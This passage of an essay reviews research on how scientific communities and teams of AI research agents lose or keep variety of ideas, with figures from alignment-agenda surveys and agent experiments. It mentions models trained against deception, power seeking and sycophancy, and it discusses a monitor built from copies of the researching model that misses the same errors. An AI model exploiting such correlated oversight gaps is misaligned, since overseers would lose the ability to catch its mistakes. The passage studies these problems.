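
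The AI helped skilled communities less in the long run. When each team could change 15 of the 20 decisions on its own, early gains often turned into losses because the teams agreed too soon on a strategy that they would otherwise have improved. A small benefit remained at the end when each team could change only 5.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the AI recommended the decisions of a random team from the top tenth, which helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely separate. In the second, it found the single computational change that would most help the team asking. This improved results in many more settings and, when teams used it sparingly, preserved diversity or slightly increased it. The gains were larger when teams spent their own effort on decisions the AI could not advise on.

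The second remedy requires an AI that can predict exactly what each change would achieve for a particular team, though results were only slightly worse when the AI sometimes made mistakes. But teams in this model can tell immediately whether advice has helped, so bad advice wastes only one round, while a real team might follow it for years.

### Copying what looks successful

Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, model scientists who cannot see how good their theories are. Between 20 and 200 agents collect data from an artificial world. Each agent's theory is a small neural network fitted to the data, and agents also copy parts of one another's networks. A theory's perceived success is how well it fits the data the agent has, and its actual success is how well it predicts new data from the region the agent's community studies.

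Across 2,301 simulations, theories looked better than they were even when agents did not copy each other, and the gap grew as the world became more complex. Louis and Dubova call this gap an illusion of understanding. The gap was larger in communities whose agents strongly preferred to copy the best-looking theories.

Strong copying of apparent success made theories more alike, improving the worst ones but weakening the best. In the worst quarter, the median error was about 114 with strong copying and 168 without a preference for copying success. In the best quarter, it was about 88 with strong copying and 68 without that preference. Copying apparent success may therefore suit a field that mainly needs to avoid bad treatments, but not one that needs a single very good theory.

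Louis and Dubova then used a computer to search for the social habits and level of theory complexity that would maximize the agents' perceived success. The search led to strong copying and the most complex theories allowed, which can fit the noise in the data as well as the pattern. Compared with communities given random settings, these communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success.

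All the agents in a run of the model copy in the same way, and a mixture of copying habits might work better. The model contains no AI, but a leaderboard that AI research agents check before choosing their next experiment would encourage the same kind of copying.

### Topics that scientists study with AI

Some evidence suggests that real science narrows when scientists use AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million research papers. According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. Hao, Xu and colleagues posted a version of the study online in December 2024, and *Nature* published it in 2026.

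According to the University of Chicago, a study involving one of its researchers found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.85 times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption is associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the number of topics studied and a 22 per cent fall in engagement between scientists.

The fall in engagement differs from the sparseness Zollman recommends because the range of topics shrinks too. That narrowing is small, however, and AI may not have caused it, since scientists may take up AI in areas that already have plenty of data and many researchers. The study also covers many older tools besides today's AI agents and leaves out computer science, so it provides little evidence about alignment research.

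### Agents that do alignment research

In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 did alignment research. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored methods from 0, no better than the weak model, to 1, as good as training on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, though one of their best methods gave no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it in Anthropic's own training.

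Each agent worked separately but shared its findings and code with the others. In one team, each agent got its own loosely described research direction, and in another the agents chose their own. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score.

Wen and colleagues measured the variety of ideas by having Claude sort them into eleven families of methods and calculating the entropy of the result:

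entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of ideas in each family. Entropy is 0 bits if all the ideas belong to one family and 1 bit if they divide evenly between two. Agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. Assigned directions prevented this. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference.

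In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a larger study in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Each team of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct one of ten faults in small models, such as deception or a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The agents all read the same survey of earlier research and could see every method, score and piece of code their teammates posted, whereas AlphaEvolve keeps its programs on separate islands.

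The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, but each team mostly used one kind of method. For excessive agreement with users, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on better answers it had generated itself. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each fault. On two faults, however, the agents switched to another kind of method partway through, when it began to score better.

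Chen and colleagues also tested whether different starting points would keep a team varied. Each team of five agents tried to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of it. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one idea that all five agents shared, and seven got five ideas from human researchers, one for each agent.

The teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to using about 3.7 families equally, while those with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits, as varied as a set of ten methods from one family and one from another. Starting with five ideas did not improve the final score either.

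This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' result. The instructions may explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues told their agents to try the human idea first but to drop it if something else clearly worked better. All five agents shared a leaderboard, so they could soon see which ideas were working better. Agents given different starting points may also need a rule that keeps each one on its own path, much as a funder can pay a laboratory to stay on an unpopular theory.

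### Whether the lost variety matters

Across the ten main runs, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the breadth of a team's ideas and its score. Teams reached about four fifths of their final score in the first quarter of the run, when their ideas were slightly more varied than later. But most searches improve fastest at the start, so variety may not have caused those gains.

Concentrating on one method does less harm when agents can test another in half an hour and score it accurately. It does more harm when the score is misleading, as in Louis and Dubova's model. Chen and colleagues had one team improve a model's resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material it reads) using a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 71 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not used, it closed 2 per cent of the gap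 on one and widened the gap on the other by 12 per cent.

Using several benchmarks produced methods that carried over much better, but ranking first on the leaderboard was still a poor predictor of performance on other tests. On an open-ended test for deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winning method 5.7, so an agent would have gained nothing on this test by copying the winner instead of the mid-ranked method. Chen and colleagues caution that they checked only four methods on each of two faults.

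### Can copies stand in for separate groups?

None of these studies measured how varied the work of an equal number of separate human groups would have been. Human groups may not be very independent either, since alignment researchers read much the same papers as the agents. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained a model to give the same answers under pressure as without it. When AI judges rated novelty out of 100, the agents' winning methods for two faults scored 39 and 42, and the human ideas scored 36 and 41.

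Copies of the same model can also miss the same mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' study, the researchers and the monitor that approved their proposals were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose a researcher makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of its results. If a reviewer catches 70 per cent of these mistakes, 3 per cent of the results still get through with one. If the reviewer misses exactly the mistakes that the researcher misses, all 10 per cent get through. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that errors missed by both humans and agents could make people confident in an alignment method that doesn't work. Benchmarks that the agents never see help to guard against this, but only for problems that have them.

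Rejecting familiar ideas is one way to force more variety. Chen and colleagues ran two teams whose agents could train a method only if an AI judge found it sufficiently surprising. The winning methods scored higher on novelty (64 and 66) than those from unrestricted teams and did at least as well on the benchmarks. On the open-ended test, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on excessive agreement with users.

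Another approach is to restrict sharing. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from one team, its best method closed 17.1 per cent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3 per cent. That was a single run, and repeated runs of the same arrangement differed by more than those two results did. Chen and colleagues didn't report whether the separated agents had more varied ideas. Neither study tried letting agents work alone and exchange findings only occasionally, the arrangement that did best in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment with people.

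Mixing different models is the most obvious remedy, but each team in both studies consisted of copies of one Claude model. Models from several companies would probably share fewer mistakes than copies do, but they learn from much of the same text, and the table of ten groups shows that even a small overlap removes most of the protection.

This would be much easier to measure with AI agents than with human groups. Chen and colleagues put the price of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so a team of five working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computing needed to train the small models. Twenty teams of copies of one model and twenty mixed teams would cost about $38,000 if the other models had similar prices. Forty teams would be enough to compare how varied the two kinds of team's ideas are and how often all the agents on a team miss the same mistake.

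## Whether alignment's many frameworks help or hinder it

Human alignment researchers have spread across a much wider range of approaches than Anthropic's teams of AI agents, which soon converged on one or two kinds of method. In Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the latest of three yearly surveys, a small team sorted a year of public work into about 70 agendas. Some are methods, some are aims, and some are little more than groups of people who work together.

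The number of frameworks depends on who classifies them. Arb first divides research by whether it looks inside a model or only at its behaviour. Another list, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), begins with the problem of specifying what people value. Its author, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, calls it a rough attempt that probably favours familiar areas.

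### How people and money are spread

Arb estimates how many people work full-time on most of its agendas. Adding up the estimates gives the following picture:

| Area | Agendas with an estimate | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: training a model until its output is what people want | 1 | more than 500 |
| Interpretability | 14 | about 380 to 930 |
| Safeguards around finished models, such as filters for harmful requests | 1 | more than 100 |
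| Several AI systems together, or the values of many different people | 5 | 35 to 55 |
| Theory | 8 | 14 to 73 |

Arb's estimates add up to about 2,000 researchers across the 51 agendas that have one, using the middle of each range, or the lower bound where Arb gives only that. Sums like this are too high because one person can appear under several agendas. About a quarter of the 2,000 do iterative alignment and about 2 per cent work on theory. Two researchers picked at random would share an agenda about one time in twelve, so the field is about as concentrated as one with twelve agendas of equal size. Sixteen agendas have ten people or fewer.

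Arb Research doesn't collect funding figures, so these staff estimates are the best available guide to how funding is distributed. The team spent about two hours on each entry, and some ranges run from 5 to 50, so small differences between agendas mean little. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), someone from AE Studio complained that the titles of all three papers listed in the company's entry were invented, as was a critique of its work. The entry has since changed.

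### How separate the agendas are

Arb names funders for about 45 agendas, not counting those that evaluate models. For 38 of these, the funders include a large AI company or Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also paid for the survey. Coefficient Giving supports at least 18.

A shared funder may spread its own misjudgements across the field. It may also be the kind of funder Wu and O'Connor want, one that keeps unpopular theories going while everyone shares results. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to be backing a single theory, since it supports both sparse coding, in which 50 to 100 researchers try to break a model's internal activity into separate concepts, and the learning-theoretic agenda, in which three people work on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

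Sharing an employer doesn't make researchers agree either. Anthropic has thirteen safety teams, whose subjects include interpretability, its models' character, and how to get useful work from a model that may be working against its developers. Arb quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he can rarely get anyone to work on anything in particular. Researchers also move between agendas. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, appears under five, which range from training methods to reading what a model knows from its internal activity.

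Less is known about training programmes. Arb's survey lists MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, as a funder of work on deception, but it does not record how many researchers attended the same programme. Shared training could give everyone the same assumptions, or it could preserve the differences if each mentor passes on one framework.

Online forums connect nearly everyone in alignment. Arb's team read a year of posts on the Alignment Forum and found many of its critiques by following links between posts on LessWrong, so rival groups evidently read one another. Alignment is therefore divided in much the same way as early electrical research was in Kuhn's account.

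### Four levels at which a field can vary

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who draws on the history of science, thinks a field should often pursue several lines of work at once, even if its question has only one right answer. He distinguishes four levels at which work can vary, and pictures evidence as objects scattered through a many-dimensional space.

A single researcher or school can use a variety of methods, which helps when the evidence is scattered and no one technique can collect it all. Archaeologists who reconstructed a human sacrifice at the Maya city of Tikal combined damage to the bodies, isotopes that indicated where the victims came from, colonial texts, oral stories, buildings and images. Einstein and Boltzmann needed only a few methods because, according to Shimi, each had found a rich vein.

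A field can also agree on one version of the problem and try different approaches to it, as chemists did when they proposed rival explanations of electrolysis. Shimi recommends this when more than one approach looks promising.

Researchers can also disagree about how to make the problem concrete. Some alignment researchers assume that very capable AI will grow out of today's methods, while others expect it to learn more like brains do. Each version of the problem shows some features and hides others. Shimi would keep several versions if more than one is productive, as nineteenth-century chemists did when they defined atoms by weight, volume or electrical behaviour. Sometimes one version is enough, as in comparative linguistics. Linguists reconstruct lost languages by treating similarities as signs of common descent and differences mostly as changes in sound, and later evidence has confirmed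 some of their very specific predictions.

The last thing that can vary is the problem itself, and Shimi is wary of varying it. Evidence about a different problem may not bear on the original question. Some problems will also be easier than others, and researchers can drift towards those and avoid the hard part. This does little harm in a field where the only aim is to learn more, but alignment researchers have one particular problem to solve. Shimi could not find a clear historical case in which varying the problem helped.

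His conditions are hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows where the evidence is until someone has looked for it. He also deliberately sets aside money, careers and psychology to work out the ideal arrangement first.

AE Studio, which has about 15 people working on alignment, comes close to stating that it aims for a portfolio of approaches. It looks for good ideas that others have overlooked, from any agenda, and builds prototypes of them. It prefers ideas that make AI systems more capable as well as better aligned. Companies are more likely to adopt such ideas, but the preference excludes any safety method that makes a system less capable.

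Kitcher's allocation model gives a rough way to judge whether the field as a whole is lopsided. Rearranged, his condition for the best split between two methods is

p₁/p₂ = e^(k(n₁ − n₂))

Suppose a hundred people give a method 63 per cent of its full chance of success, so that k is 0.01. It would then be right to have 500 people on iterative alignment and three on the learning-theoretic agenda only if iterative alignment were about 144 times as likely to work, which few people would claim. But companies pay for iterative alignment partly because it improves their products, so nobody assigned all 500 purely to solve the alignment problem.

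Other imbalances look reasonable. About 150 people try to reverse-engineer models, and about five work on heuristic explanations, a more mathematical attempt to predict when a network will behave badly. This split is right if reverse engineering is about four times as promising as heuristic explanations. Kitcher's warning about critical mass also applies, because a fourth person on a team of three may add less than the formula implies.

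### Whether the work adds up

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers' efforts do not combine to produce faster progress. If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. He thought that each talented newcomer with a vision of their own starts in a new direction and does not speed up existing researchers' work. He considered this normal for a young field, but worried that extra people and money therefore do little to speed up progress, so the field needs many years of sequential work.

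The sixteen smallest agendas fit Soares's description. But agendas that don't speed each other up can raise the chance that one of them succeeds. If each of the sixteen had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 39 per cent. Kuhn's argument about spreading risk is about how likely a field is to get an answer at all, while Soares is concerned with how long the work takes.

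Some researchers dispute the premise, pointing out that interpretability and scalable oversight have each grown a good deal and have several groups working on them. They add that an idea may be unproductive if someone has worked on it for years without persuading anyone to join. Newcomers could also form their own views to narrow the options, then defer to others on the final choice instead of each inventing a strategy. As AI systems improve, it should become clearer which directions are worth following.

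Recent work partly supports both sides. In 2025 the research group Truthful AI found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many other ways. Arb Research lists 17 publications on this effect within the year, including an OpenAI study of the internal model features that control it. So interpretability researchers were soon studying a result that came from behavioural tests.

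Sparse coding is a less successful example, although the survey lists 44 publications on it, more than on reverse engineering. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the method did poorly on practical tasks and gave it a lower priority. Another paper found that two runs of the method on the same data can find different concepts. Many people had built on each other's work, but that isn't enough if the method they share is weak.

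### Whether the field drifts to easy problems

In December 2024 John Wentworth made a complaint almost opposite to Soares's. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that researchers who take on the hardest parts of the problem make no visible progress for a long time, and many leave or change topic. Those who choose easier problems get results, which bring them funding and recruits. Over the years easy problems come to dominate, although nobody planned it. Shimi's warning about varying the problem describes the same danger.

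Both complaints can be true, since Soares was talking about a few people with strong visions and Wentworth about most of the others. On that reading, alignment's theorists cooperate too little, and the rest of the field lacks variety.

Arb's data are only partly relevant to Wentworth's claim. The website version of the survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, and 6 that address corrigibility, which means building a capable system that doesn't resist correction or shutdown. Six may be enough, since nobody knows how many agendas a problem needs. Arb also judges that at least eleven agendas aim at the worst case, in which systems seek power and deceive people from the start. Those agendas have between about 160 and 500 researchers, of whom 100 to 200 work on reverse engineering. An agenda can also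 aim at the worst case without making progress on it.

A single year's survey can't show a drift. Arb Research's survey lists about 800 links, up from 300 the year before and 200 the year before that, but the team also searched harder, which may explain some of the increase. The team admits that the survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so it probably misses some of the slow, obscure research that Wentworth wants more of.

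### Whether to settle the foundations first

Another argument, made on the field's forums, is that researchers should work directly on their disagreements about foundations. In most sciences such disagreements fade without special effort, because rival frameworks predict different results and someone runs the experiment. Alignment frameworks differ mainly about systems far more capable than today's, which nobody can test yet, and there may be no second attempt if the first such system goes wrong. Researchers can therefore make steady progress within a framework without learning whether it is sound.

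People who hold this view want researchers to agree on whether an agenda would help align a very capable system if it succeeded, but they don't want everyone to work on the same thing. They suggest that researchers state their assumptions, hold conferences on them, and invite outsiders to criticize them.

Stuart Armstrong's work on learning human values is an example of such an attack. He showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what somebody wants, because any set of values fits any behaviour under suitable assumptions about the person's mistakes. A chess player who loses may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. The result cast doubt on a whole line of research, and Armstrong reached it without an advanced AI system.

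Doing this more formally risks letting one journal or group decide which foundations are respectable, which would reduce the variety the exercise is supposed to protect.

### Six conditions for useful fragmentation

The models, experiments and historical cases suggest that fragmentation is most useful when early results are a poor guide, groups make their mistakes independently, findings eventually reach other groups, groups share some test, the field has time, and people can revive abandoned ideas. Whether fragmentation helps alignment depends on the kind of fragmentation, which can be few links between groups, different theories or different standards.

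**Early results are a poor guide.** Alignment meets this condition because experiments on current models may tell us little about much more capable ones, even if the results are accurate and not the product of bad luck, as in the trials of Zollman's doctors. Researchers disagree about how little. According to Arb Research, iterative alignment rests on about ten assumptions, for example that models won't deceive people competently at the first attempt and that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment. If all ten were necessary and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they all hold would be about 35 per cent. The real assumptions overlap and some may be unnecessary, but the risk that one fails is still a good reason to have people working on different theories. It doesn't justify cutting links between researchers, because withholding current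 results wouldn't make them more informative about future systems.

**Groups make their mistakes independently.** Alignment meets this condition poorly. The theories differ, but most of the people who do experiments study similar language models, draw on the same few funders and read the same forums. The small group behind an agenda called high-actuation spaces points out that interpretability depends on AI continuing to run as it does now, as linear algebra on graphics chips. If later systems use something else, methods that read or alter a model's internal activity may all fail together. As with the ten olive groups, even a small common cause removes much of the protection that having many groups would give. The 70 agendas therefore offer much less variety of theory than their number suggests. The theorists, who depend least on today's models, make up about one researcher in fifty.

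Published findings eventually reach other groups, and Anthropic and OpenAI even tested each other's models in a joint exercise in 2025. Ideas can take longer to spread than data. One researcher quoted by Arb Research describes a decade in which research partnerships slowly drifted apart. Then, after a talk much like those the researcher had been giving for a year, a conversation with a colleague suddenly became useful, and the group seemed to have "arrived at a shared space". This is only an anecdote, but it resembles the pattern that did well in Derex and Boyd's experiments, where groups alternated between separate work and contact. Arb's team saw only public work, so private documents and unpublished company research may spread less well. Alignment is not generally short of links between groups, and the evidence doesn't suggest that having fewer would help.

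Alignment has shared tests for parts of the problem. Interpretability researchers have benchmarks for their own methods, and Arb Research lists a study that compared techniques for honesty and lie detection on a set of deliberately dishonest models, much like the contests to find a hidden goal. No test yet shows whether a method will work on systems more capable than people, which is where the frameworks differ most. So different standards are the kind of fragmentation that most clearly holds the field back. Researchers might reduce these differences by agreeing in advance on what would count as helping.

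Nobody knows whether the alignment field has time to explore many frameworks. Arb reports that leaders of large AI companies have given dates from mid-2027 to 2035 for fully automated AI research, and that one expects superintelligence by 2030. The field grows by about 20 per cent a year, so by early 2028 it would be only about 50 per cent larger than in late 2025. If time is short, limiting links between research groups has greater drawbacks as a way to preserve variety than having them work from different theories. Different standards do more harm as the deadline approaches, because developers can't wait for the frameworks to agree. AI agents could speed up the small research agendas, at least where a computer can score the results.

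**People can revive abandoned ideas.** Alignment partly meets this condition. Most of the work stays online, and Arb keeps a list of inactive agendas called the Graveyard. Researchers can also keep working on an idea after it is criticized, as they have with debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge the answer. Debate drew a well-known critique in 2022, but researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute were still developing it in 2025.

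Skills are harder to preserve than papers, and this matters most when the aim is to keep different theories alive. If the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda took other jobs, a newcomer would have to learn the subject from their writing. In simulations by Derex and colleagues, groups of ten kept losing what they had invented. Keeping two people on each of the sixteen smallest agendas would mean paying 32 people, less than 2 per cent of the field's estimated staff.
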